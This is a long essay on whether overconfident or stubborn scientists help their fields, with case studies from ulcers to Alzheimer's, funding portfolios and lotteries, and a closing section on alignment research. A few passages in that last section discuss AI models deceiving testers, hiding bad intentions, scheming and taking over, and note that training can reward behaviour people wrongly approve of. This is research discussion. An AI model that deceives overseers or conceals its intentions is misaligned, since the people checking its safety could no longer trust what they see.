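Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, and their major cause is a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid or stress. *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié* (Berche, 2021) lists researchers who saw bacteria in human stomachs from 1875 onward. In 1919 two Japanese researchers passed spiral bacteria from cats to mice, rabbits and guinea pigs, and protected the rabbits with a syphilis drug. Berche says doctors ignored this because medicine and veterinary science had little contact.

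In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria. Zollman, like most people who tell the story, blamed this study for the abandonment of the bacterial theory.

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, point out that Palmer used a stain that shows tissue well but these bacteria poorly. Two Boston researchers had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and stressed the need for a silver stain, but Palmer didn't use it, though he cited their paper. Berche thinks Palmer missed the bacteria because he waited too long to analyze his samples. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, and that scientists had communicated too little, not too much.

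Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, doubt that Palmer's study made much difference. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before it appeared. The letters "acid" occurred in 145 of them, but only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Most of the papers were American, so the bacterial theory may have been more common elsewhere, but it had nearly disappeared from these journals before Palmer published.

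The bacterial theory of ulcers lost support partly because its supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria. From 1915 Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses caused ulcers, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Other researchers couldn't replicate his results, and doctors came to see the treatment as dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, surgeons had some success cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and a wave of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War seemed to support the theory that stress caused them.

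If Radomski and colleagues are right, the stronger beliefs that Zollman suggested would have made little difference in 1954, because hardly anyone was still working on the bacterial theory. They also had trouble finding any other case in which a misleading result persuaded a whole field to drop a good theory. More often, they say, some scientists disagree and a controversy follows. Stubborn people may prevent such mistakes, or the mistakes may be rare anyway. A list of famous cases can't show which explanation is right.

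### Lykoudis, who was right but couldn't prove it

John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor, is the best example in the ulcer story of a scientist whose confidence exceeded his evidence. In 1958 he treated his own bleeding ulcer with antibiotics, recovered, and became convinced that ulcers were an infection. His recovery was weak evidence for this, since ulcers often heal and return without treatment. He patented a mixture of antibiotics and other drugs, and by his death in 1980 he had reportedly treated about 30,000 patients, but he never ran a controlled trial. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, drug companies turned him down, and the Greek authorities fined him.

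Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* argues that Lykoudis's contemporaries had little reason to believe him. Doctors could not yet look inside the stomach easily, so they often had to diagnose ulcers from symptoms and judge treatments by whether patients felt better. A quack with a useless remedy could also have reported that his patients felt better. But in 1967 Lykoudis proposed a trial in which a state hospital would treat 50 patients with his mixture and 50 with the usual methods. Even if an official had given the mixture only a 5% chance of curing ulcers, the trial would have been well worth running, because ulcers affected up to a tenth of the population.

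A calibrated person therefore had good reason to test the idea, but not to treat thousands of patients as if it were proven. Lykoudis's patients bore the risk that he was wrong, and patients elsewhere suffered because nobody tested his idea.

### How Warren and Marshall succeeded

Stubborn holdouts do not seem to have rescued the bacterial theory of ulcers, because none of them made the breakthrough. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) recounts that the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed the bacteria by accident in 1979 during routine work. Warren says in the Australian Academy of Science's *Dr Robin Warren, pathologist* that nobody involved knew that anyone had seen them before.

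Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined Warren in 1981. They examined 100 patients, including 13 with ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, and found the bacteria in all 13. If half of patients had the bacteria, with or without ulcers, the chance of finding them in all 13 would be one in 8,192. So it probably wasn't a coincidence, but ulcers might have made people easier to infect. Marshall was nonetheless convinced by 1983 that the bacteria were the main cause of ulcers. Thagard notes that Marshall was new to the field and had few established beliefs to give up. This may explain his willingness to accept the idea just as well as overconfidence does.

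In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He began vomiting within days, and a biopsy showed that his stomach was inflamed and full of bacteria. In the Australian Academy of Science's 2008 interview, *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, he says that if nothing had happened, "I would probably be wrong". He was stubborn toward his critics, but he chose an experiment that could have changed his mind.

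The experiment showed only that the bacteria cause inflammation. Stronger evidence that they cause ulcers came from treating patients. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. In a 1993 Austrian trial, ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. The US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics the next year. While the argument went on, patients were still having their stomachs removed or bleeding to death, according to Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth*.

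Marshall may well have been overconfident in 1983, and his overconfidence may have helped him keep going. But a calibrated doctor who gave the theory a 20% chance would also have wanted to run those trials, because ulcers were common and antibiotics were cheap.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed out that similar fossils and rocks occur on opposite sides of oceans, and that places with mild climates today contain traces of ancient ice. Most geologists rejected his proposal until the 1960s.

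Fano and Macchia argue in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* that geologists in the 1930s could rationally have accepted Wegener's theory. They estimate that the evidence from ancient climates, the fossils and the rocks were each nine times as likely if the continents had moved as if they hadn't, and they treat the three kinds of evidence as nearly independent. On those figures, a geologist who began with 1% credence in the theory should have reached 88% before considering the evidence against it. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. If each kind of evidence had been only three times as likely, the same geologist would have reached 21%.

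Wegener's theory of continental drift also faced good objections. According to the American Physical Society, Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation or a slow astronomical motion might push the continents, and physicists calculated that these forces were much too weak. *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021) treats both the early disagreement and the later consensus as rational. A geologist could reasonably have doubted the theory, but even a 21% chance that it was right would have justified having some people work on it.

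Wegener overrated some of his evidence. He used old longitude measurements to argue that Greenland was moving west. In 1937 the director of the Danish Geodetic Survey, quoted in *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland*, said that Wegener had put the rate at about 20 meters a year and had overestimated the accuracy of the measurements. Surveys with better instruments in 1927 and 1936 found practically no movement. The University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics* reports a lower estimate of 11 meters a year and says Wegener admitted that the data were poor. The real rate is about 2.5 centimeters a year.

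Others also found what the theory had led them to expect. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper article archived by Papers Past, reported a new measurement that put Greenland 615 meters west of its 1870 position. The writer thought this proved the theory "indubitably". At the real rate, Greenland would have moved about a meter and a half in that time, so nearly all of the 615 meters was error.

INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes Philip Lake's 1922 complaint that Wegener was "advocating a cause" and was blind to contrary evidence. This sounds like the committed advocate whom Peters defends, and in this case Wegener was broadly right.

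Wegener himself suffered much of the harm from his stubbornness. According to the US Geological Survey, he searched for years without finding a university post in Germany. He died in Greenland in 1930. Geologists later changed their minds, largely because new instruments had shown how the seafloor spreads. His persistence kept the idea under discussion, but we don't know how much later they would have accepted it without him.

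### The neural network holdouts

A neural network is a computer program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks can't perform certain easy tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their proof didn't cover networks with more layers, but many researchers lost interest in those too. Earlier hype probably made the disappointment worse. In 1958 the US Navy told reporters it expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious.

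Geoffrey Hinton started a doctorate on neural networks in 1972, and his supervisor tried to persuade him to work on something else. He had reason to continue, because brains were evidence that large networks of simple units could learn to see, and nobody had shown that artificial ones couldn't. The approach also had some successes. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularized an effective method for training networks with several layers, and in the 1990s Yann LeCun's networks read handwritten numbers on bank checks. Other methods became more fashionable, partly because researchers didn't yet have enough data or computing power for large networks. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image recognition competition, misidentifying about 15% of images while the runner-up misidentified about 26%.

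The holdouts were sometimes right to be confident in the general approach but wrong about how it would work. In 2006 Hinton and others thought the key to training deep networks was to train each layer on unlabeled data first. Within a few years researchers found that they could usually skip that step if they had enough labeled examples and computing power.

They also risked little by being stubborn, since they needed only modest grants and computers and would mostly have lost their own time if they had failed. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small program that brought several of them together, so the variety of approaches didn't depend on their confidence alone. This case is good evidence for the value of tenacity but weaker evidence for overconfidence, because a researcher who gave neural networks a one-in-five chance of success could also have justified the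 work.

### N-rays and cold fusion

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected it by watching for a spark or a glowing screen to brighten slightly. X-rays and radioactivity were recent discoveries, so another new ray was plausible. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect, but many others couldn't see it.

In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, Wood secretly removed a prism the experiment needed, and the experimenters kept reporting the same readings. Most physicists then lost interest, but Blondlot kept believing in N-rays. A calibrated person might have tried one more experiment that recorded brightness without relying on the human eye, and then stopped. The main harm was to Blondlot's reputation, although other scientists also wasted time on N-rays.

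In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device, a claim that became known as cold fusion. They ran an electric current through heavy water using a palladium electrode and reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Known fusion reactions that gave off that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill the people in the room. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the heat, and by November a panel for the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unconvincing.

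Many laboratories were right to spend a few weeks checking the claim, even though success was unlikely, because cheap fusion would be so valuable. Fleischmann and Pons carried on for years in a Toyota-supported laboratory in France, which closed in 1998 without a convincing result. Utah's taxpayers had put several million dollars into a cold fusion institute, which lasted about two years. Google later funded a careful search by around 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. Their work is a good example of pursuit without belief, because they looked seriously for an effect they thought unlikely. They also learned some useful things about measuring heat and handling metals that absorb hydrogen.

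### Duesberg and AIDS

The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg was known for studying viruses that cause cancer when he argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS mainly on recreational drugs and AZT, an early HIV treatment. The evidence that HIV caused AIDS was already strong in 1987, but skeptics could still ask how the virus did its damage and why people took years to fall ill.

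Their position soon became untenable. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British people with hemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Among those with severe hemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 uninfected people died each year, while the rate among infected people had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. From 1996, combinations of drugs against HIV greatly reduced deaths from AIDS. Duesberg's theory had predicted the opposite, but he did not change his mind.

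In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed Duesberg and other doubters to an advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists. His government delayed providing HIV drugs through public hospitals. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg and his colleagues made the policy seem scientifically respectable, though he shares the blame with Mbeki and his ministers, who made the decisions, and with other denialists who influenced them.

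Someone with an accurate credence might have kept studying unexplained features of AIDS, but wouldn't have advised a government as if HIV were harmless. Popper's defense of the dogmatic scientist depends on other scientists judging the dogmatist's claims. In this case a politician judged them, and his mistake harmed people who had never heard of Duesberg.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

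In most of these cases a minority held out, but critics of the amyloid hypothesis accuse the majority of being stubborn. According to the hypothesis, Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid beta builds up in the brain. Genetic evidence strongly supports this. Some rare mutations that increase amyloid, or make it more likely to clump, cause early-onset Alzheimer's, and another mutation that reduces amyloid protects against the disease.

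For two decades, however, nearly every drug that targeted amyloid failed to help patients, and a few made their thinking worse. Supporters replied that the drugs had removed too little amyloid or that patients had taken them too late. Both replies are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Lakatos described, and they could have been either reasonable explanations or excuses. Critics said that the field's leaders had meanwhile kept money from other approaches.

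The supporters' explanation then had some success. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, published in the 2023 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the drug lecanemab removed much of the amyloid. Over 18 months, patients on the drug declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. That is 27% less decline, but a difference of less than half a point. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. A second drug, donanemab, had broadly similar results.

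Amyloid clearly plays some part in the disease, but as of 2026 researchers still disagree about how much it explains and whether the drugs' benefits are large enough for patients to notice. The 2024 retraction of a famous 2006 paper for manipulated images didn't settle the dispute, because the genetic evidence for the hypothesis never depended on that paper.

The evidence justified continuing to study amyloid, but not necessarily the share of money and people that amyloid received. A calibrated funder could have continued the work while spending more on alternatives. Patients in failed trials have already suffered some of the harm. If the critics are right, later patients will suffer too, because better treatments will arrive later than they could have.

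### Counting the scientists nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who succeeded and so remained visible. Suppose 1,000 scientists defend ideas that their fields have rejected, and 20 of them are right. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and 30 of the other 980, a third of the stubborn scientists we read about will have been right, compared with 2% of the whole group. Science-Based Medicine similarly warns that most people who compare themselves to Galileo are cranks.

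Even a 2% success rate might be worthwhile. If the 1,000 scientists spent ten years each, every correct idea took 500 years of work. A cure for a common disease would justify that much work, unless someone else would have found it soon anyway. Lykoudis's persistence may not have brought the ulcer cure forward at all, because Warren found the bacteria without any help from him.

There is also a bias in the other direction. If everyone gave up on a true idea and nobody has returned to it, we don't know that giving up was a mistake. Such cases would strengthen the case for stubbornness, but nobody can count them.

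A fair count would start with a list of unpopular ideas drawn up before anyone knew which were right. Radomski and colleagues suggest looking for old funding applications based on the bacterial theory, and researchers could do the same for a whole field by following every proposal that funders rejected in a given year. They would need to include both the scientists who gave up and those who continued, and to record what each one believed separately from what she worked on. They would also need to estimate how much sooner each discovery came because someone persisted, and add up what students, funders and patients lost.

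The count would also have to run for a very long time, because someone counting in 1950 would have listed Wegener among the failures.

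## Portfolios: whether institutions can supply the variety instead

Google's search for cold fusion required only a company willing to pay for the work, even if nobody involved believed in cold fusion. If funders can arrange this routinely, a field can keep unlikely programs going without anyone overrating them. Premise 4, that no arrangement with fewer drawbacks gives the same variety, would then be false.

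In the three-agenda example, a funder could pay ten researchers to work on each agenda, and everyone involved could know the true odds.

### Reserved shares and prizes

The simplest arrangement is to reserve part of a budget for approaches that will probably fail. This resembles ε-greedy, a standard strategy for bandit problems. A researcher who follows it usually uses the method that has worked best so far, but with a small probability, ε, she tries another. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives an example in which ε is zero and a single unlucky trial can make her abandon the better method permanently. With a fixed, positive ε, she eventually returns to it, but she also keeps testing bad methods long after it is clear which one is best. Some versions therefore reduce ε over time.

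In Justin and colleagues' simulations, researchers needed to explore only 1 time in 200. A real scientist who explored that rarely couldn't learn a rival program, but a funder supporting 200 scientists can get the same amount of exploration by paying one of them to work on it full-time.

Prizes supply variety less well than grants do. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million, the prize is $10 million, and a scientist's program has a 5% chance of winning. If she knows that, she expects to win $0.5 million on average and stays out. If she wrongly believes her chance is 20%, she expects $2 million and enters. Without that mistake, she would enter only if the prize exceeded $20 million. Prizes may therefore depend on overconfidence rather than replace it, whereas a grant pays for the attempt whatever the scientist believes about her chances.

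A prize also requires judges who can recognize a solution. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. It awarded a total of $274,000 to 56 proposals, but none solved the problem, so the judges were rewarding promising ideas.

### Why scientists leave exploring to one another

Scientists could also explore without being asked. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman 2016) criticizes the common assumption that science does best when institutions leave scientists alone. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* describes their model, in which eight researchers use the ε-greedy strategy to choose between two options. One option always yields 0, and the other yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. A researcher who tries the better option 50 times has about a 22%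 chance of getting an average result below zero, and without exploration she would then abandon it.

Groups of researchers who rarely explored did better in a cycle, where each heard from only two others, while groups who explored more did better in a complete network. Their exploration supplied the variety, so they could share all their results without settling too early. As with the Zollman effect, these differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

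The researcher who explores bears the loss if it takes time from other work, but everyone benefits from the results. Suppose a researcher loses 1 unit of work by testing an unpopular method, and the result is worth 2 units to everyone who hears it. A researcher working alone would run the test. In a group of eight who share results, each would rather wait for somebody else to do it. If they can't coordinate and all behave alike, none of them has a reason to change her behavior when each runs the test with a probability of about 9%. There is then a 50% chance that at least one of the other seven will test the method, so waiting is worth 1 unit on average, the same as the net gain from testing. But there is a 45% chance that nobody tests it, although the result would be worth 16 units to the group.

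Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that scientists left to themselves will explore less than is best for the community, and that funders and award-givers may be able to correct this. In the example, a funder who paid one researcher 1 unit would get the test done. An overconfident researcher might do it unpaid, but only if she happened to overrate that method.

### Which sources of variety would anyone choose?

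In 2023 the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed the sources of variety in these simulations and asked which ones a real community could or should use. They rejected most of them. Limiting communication would be impractical, because scientists want to talk to one another, and it would waste good data. The variety that arises when a dominant group ignores a marginalized one isn't worth the injustice.

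They were more cautious about stubbornness and confirmation bias. Mild forms of these traits might already do some good, so a campaign to remove them could backfire. But they thought promoting either trait was risky, because scientific communities have split over matters of fact before and deep psychological traits are hard to adjust. This matches the earlier distinction between tolerating overconfidence and encouraging it.

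Wu and O'Connor favored three approaches. Funders should coordinate research and support less popular work. Governments should require companies to share their research, perhaps after a delay, since companies learn from public science while keeping their own results private. And institutions should recruit scientists from more varied backgrounds and promote the work of scientists their fields have overlooked.

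Because a laboratory can't easily change topics, Wu and O'Connor suggested that funders could protect a few laboratories that always work on unpopular approaches, instead of asking everyone to explore occasionally. Scientists there would be less likely to make a discovery and get the credit for it, so Wu and O'Connor thought it might be fair to compensate them. They also saw two obstacles. Businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States, which limits what public funders can coordinate. Experts also often disagree about which theories are promising, and then nobody knows the best allocation.

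### Grants that tolerate failure

Scientists may take more risks if they can fail without losing their funding. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this by comparing two American funders of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it doesn't renew their appointments, it gives them time to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds defined projects for shorter periods, and scientists who have little to show for a grant may struggle to renew it.

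Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. They weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. Afterwards, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, and moved further from their previous topics. One would expect more papers at both extremes from scientists who had started taking bigger risks.

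The HHMI study is strong evidence that a funder can change how much scientists explore without changing how much they believe in their programs. It doesn't isolate the effect of tolerating failure, because HHMI also provides prestige and generous funding, and it may have picked scientists who were about to do well. The study also followed individuals, so it doesn't show whether their fields tried a wider range of approaches.

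Someone also has to be willing to make risky grants. The economist Richard Carson and colleagues asked people to choose which hypothetical research projects to fund, and paid them in a way that favored riskier choices. Most participants still chose safer projects, giving up a better chance of a large payoff. Those more comfortable with risk in general were more likely to fund breakthroughs. A funder that wants variety may therefore need to choose its decision-makers carefully or use a rule that overrides their caution.

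### Drawing lots

A lottery is one such rule, and it has some appeal because ordinary peer review already involves a lot of luck. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 grant applications, which estimated that only 9% would have won funding no matter which reviewers judged them.

Hardly any funder chooses entirely by lottery. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains that reviewers usually remove the weak proposals first, and the funder then draws lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that do this, including the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, but points out a flaw in the method. If two proposals pass the first stage, the funder may draw one and reject the other even when the rejected one is clearly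 better.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* makes the best theoretical case for lotteries. It adds a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape of hills. In its simulations, scientists complete projects lasting two to seven years and then compete with newcomers for their next grant. Under peer review, the funder picks the most valuable projects among those that resemble earlier work, because it can't judge the others. Over 50 simulated years, a lottery produced more valuable discoveries than peer review on landscapes with at least 10,000 possible projects. A mixed system, which spent half the money on the best familiar projects and half on a lottery among unfamiliar ones, also outperformed peer review, even when reviewers could judge projects about twice as unfamiliar.

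Lotteries do well in this model because reviewers can't judge every proposal accurately. If they could, picking the best proposals would work at least as well. Avin also assumes that all scientists are equally able and complete every project they start, so a lottery never funds someone who can't do the work.

Most results from real lotteries concern who applies and who wins. The British Academy reports that applications for its small grants rose from about 600 to over 1,100 after it introduced a lottery, and that around 60% pass the quality check in each round. Knoke, writing for the Volkswagen Foundation, reports that the foundation's partial lottery produced a more diverse group of grantees. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* found that women led 23% more of the funded projects after a German funder began drawing lots first and reviewing only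 the winners, and estimated that this method cost 68% less than conventional review. Lotteries may therefore save money, but these findings don't establish that they lead to more discoveries.

A newer study, Technopolis (2026), evaluated the results of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, which gives small grants to radical ideas and awards some of them by lottery. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, citations to work funded by the program varied significantly more than citations to the fund's conventional projects. A funder of long shots should want more variation, provided it includes more great successes as well as more failures. But the program also asks for unusual ideas and hides applicants' names from reviewers, so the lottery may not be the cause of the extra variation.

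A lottery can also only fund proposals that researchers submit. Suppose 90 sound proposals are about the favorite agenda, 10 are about others, and there is money for 20. On average the lottery will fund 18 proposals about the favorite agenda and 2 about the others, and about one time in ten it will fund none about the others. A funder who wants two grants to go to unpopular agendas should reserve two for that purpose.

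### Should one enthusiast be enough?

Some funders let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one such "golden ticket" since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Like the argument for overconfidence, the idea assumes that one person's strong support is valuable even when colleagues disagree.

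Wang tested that assumption on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared ways of choosing which of them to accept if the conference had taken 10% more papers each year. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later received about as many citations as papers drawn at random. Papers with the highest average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points. Once the average score was known, a lone enthusiast's support did not clearly help predict later citations.

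This counts against treating a reviewer's enthusiasm as a sign of hidden quality. The test may slightly understate the value of golden tickets, though. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably use it more carefully than she gives out high scores, and average citations could miss the rare breakthrough that the ticket is for. The study also used finished papers, so it can't show whether enthusiasm helps a researcher complete a difficult project.

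### Who divides the money and people in alignment research?

Much alignment research happens inside AI companies, which decide what their staff work on. Outside them, a few organizations strongly influence which agendas get money and people.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said it would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the possible benefits were large enough. That is close to funding the opening example's program while knowing it has a 10% chance of success. In February 2025, the organization offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas involved testing, studying or looking inside neural networks, but it also invited theoretical work and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.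 It was clearly seeking variety, but listing an area doesn't guarantee it money. If the best applications are all about one area, that area may get most of the funding.

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. It tries to bring in people from outside the field, and its research topics include complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as more familiar ones such as monitoring AI systems. This may be a good way to find new approaches, because newcomers don't yet know which ones the field considers hopeless.

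MATS, a training program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, influences which research agendas people work on. For its winter 2024–25 program, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 trainees, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. Its staff wrote that they wanted to choose mentors using opinions from experts with a range of perspectives in the field. MATS therefore tries to support a mixture of research, but a trainee mostly learns whatever agenda her mentor already believes in. If the experts all doubt an agenda, it may get no trainees.

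The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses disagreement more directly. Several advisers assess the applications separately, and the process is designed to favor projects that at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others aren't. This process is similar to a golden ticket, so Wang's results give some reason for caution. But the fund chooses among organizations and plans, and one adviser may know something about them that the others don't.

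### Where portfolios fall short

With so few funders, one funder's mistake can affect the whole field. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good agenda. The chance that all five overlook it is about 0.2% if their mistakes are independent, but could be close to 30% if they all rely on the same experts. Alignment funders do overlap. Coefficient Giving has been one of MATS's main supporters, and the Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. Funders' staff also read many of the same papers and may share assumptions about how AI will develop. Because twenty agendas supported by one funder can all fail for the same reason, a stubborn researcher who ignores the experts still adds variety, if only by making different mistakes.

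Funders also need somebody to propose the work. They can invite applications on a neglected topic, as Coefficient Giving did with its moonshots, but an agenda usually needs a researcher who will develop it, recruit colleagues and keep going after a bad year. In alignment research, as elsewhere, that person's commitment often keeps the program staffed and funded. People who overrate an idea are more likely to apply for money for it, and their applications may be more convincing. So even a perfectly calibrated funder could end up with a portfolio full of overconfident researchers.

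That is only a partial defense of premise 4, because the funder could offer better pay or longer grants until calibrated people applied too. HHMI's success suggests some would. But variety would then cost the funder more, and an overconfident researcher who will work for less might be the better choice if her mistake does little harm.

Finally, funders and researchers both need results to justify the funding. MATS trainees have only about three months for their main project, so it makes sense for them to choose one that will produce a result in that time. A young researcher who spends a year on a difficult theoretical question may have no paper when she applies for her next grant. Funders could protect her with long grants like HHMI's, but those suit a field that can wait years to learn whether a risky project succeeded. Many people in AI safety expect powerful systems within a few years,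 so it is understandable if they prefer work that might help before then.

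## Feedback: what overconfidence does when results say little, as in alignment research

An alignment researcher who needs a result within three months can usually get one by testing a method on a current model. But if she wants to know whether the method would still work on a far more capable system, that result may be weak evidence. In Zollman's bandit model, undue optimism about a method fades with use because every trial ends in a clear success or failure. Overconfidence can last much longer when results are less clear.

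### Quick answers and slow ones

Some alignment questions can be answered quickly. One is whether a training method reduces sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. A researcher can train a small model with the method for half an hour, compare its test scores before and after, and then try the method on a larger model.

It is much harder to find out whether a method will work on models more capable than the people testing them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. These models often write out their bad intentions or deceive people in obvious ways, and a more capable model might do neither. Nobody can safely test a more capable model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore use substitutes,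 such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to more capable ones. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* adds that if people build a system able to take over the world and fail to stop it from wanting to, they won't get a second chance.

Other researchers expect to have more chances to get alignment right. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment has turned out less difficult than people feared, because researchers can get it wrong repeatedly without disaster and learn from their mistakes. He argues that AI has improved smoothly, so no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also expects progress to come from repeated experiments, and describes the lack of significant scheming among current models as encouraging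 because it means they can monitor one another. If this view is right, each generation of models gives some evidence about the next, and people can correct an overrated method before it does great harm.

### How long a mistaken belief lasts

Suppose a research program is failing. One researcher gives it a 95% chance of success and her colleague gives it 50%. Each new result is twice as likely if the program is failing as if it is sound, so by Bayes's rule each result halves the odds of success. The first researcher starts with odds of 19 to 1 and needs seven results before her credence falls to 20% or less, while her colleague starts with even odds and needs two. If each result were only 1.1 times as likely under failure, both would need far more results.

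| Each result favors failure by | From 95% to 20% | From 50% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 7 results | 2 results |
| 1.1 to 1 | 46 results | 15 results |

With one result a month, starting at 95% confidence instead of 50% delays the first researcher by five months when feedback is strong and by more than two and a half years when it is weak.

The table is optimistic because it leaves out misleading results. Suppose instead that a failing program fails each test two-thirds of the time and a sound one fails it a third of the time. Each failure still counts 2 to 1 against the program, but each success now counts 2 to 1 in its favor. On average, the first researcher needs 21 tests and her colleague needs 6. With weak tests, which a failing program fails 52% of the time and a sound one 48%, the first researcher needs 966 and her colleague needs 315, which would take the colleague 26 years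 at one test a month.

Weak feedback also makes researchers more likely to drop a good program. A sound program has a 12% chance of failing most of its first eleven tests if the tests are strong, and a 44% chance if they are weak. Six failures in eleven weak tests are little evidence against a program, so a calibrated researcher lowers her credence only from 50% to 48%. But if she always works on the program she thinks most likely to be sound, and she gives a rival 49%, she will switch. The overconfident researcher, who starts at 95%, would barely lower her credence after the same results, so she would stay.

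Weak feedback therefore makes overconfidence both more useful and more harmful. Overconfidence keeps people working through meaningless setbacks, but it also keeps them on failing programs for years. A calibrated researcher could get much of the benefit by refusing to switch programs over small differences. With the ten-point margin from Frey and Šešelja's simulations, she would stay until her failures outnumbered her successes by five.

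Feedback can also be misleading. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that training a model on human feedback fixes some problems but makes the rest harder to see, because it favors behavior that people wrongly approve of. A failing method could then produce results that look good, and each result would make both calibrated and overconfident researchers more wrong about the method.

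Even correct results can make a field overconfident if researchers combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers which all suggest that a new model is safe but share an assumption. If each paper favors safety by 2 to 1, a reader who starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent will end up 99.9% sure the model is safe. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, she should be only about 90% sure. That makes the model about a hundred times as likely to be unsafe as she thought.

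### Why researchers drift toward easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers choose problems for how easy they are rather than how much they matter. He compares these researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge their answers. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Wentworth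 thinks Bob has not helped with any problem that matters, but funders can measure Bob's output far more easily than its importance.

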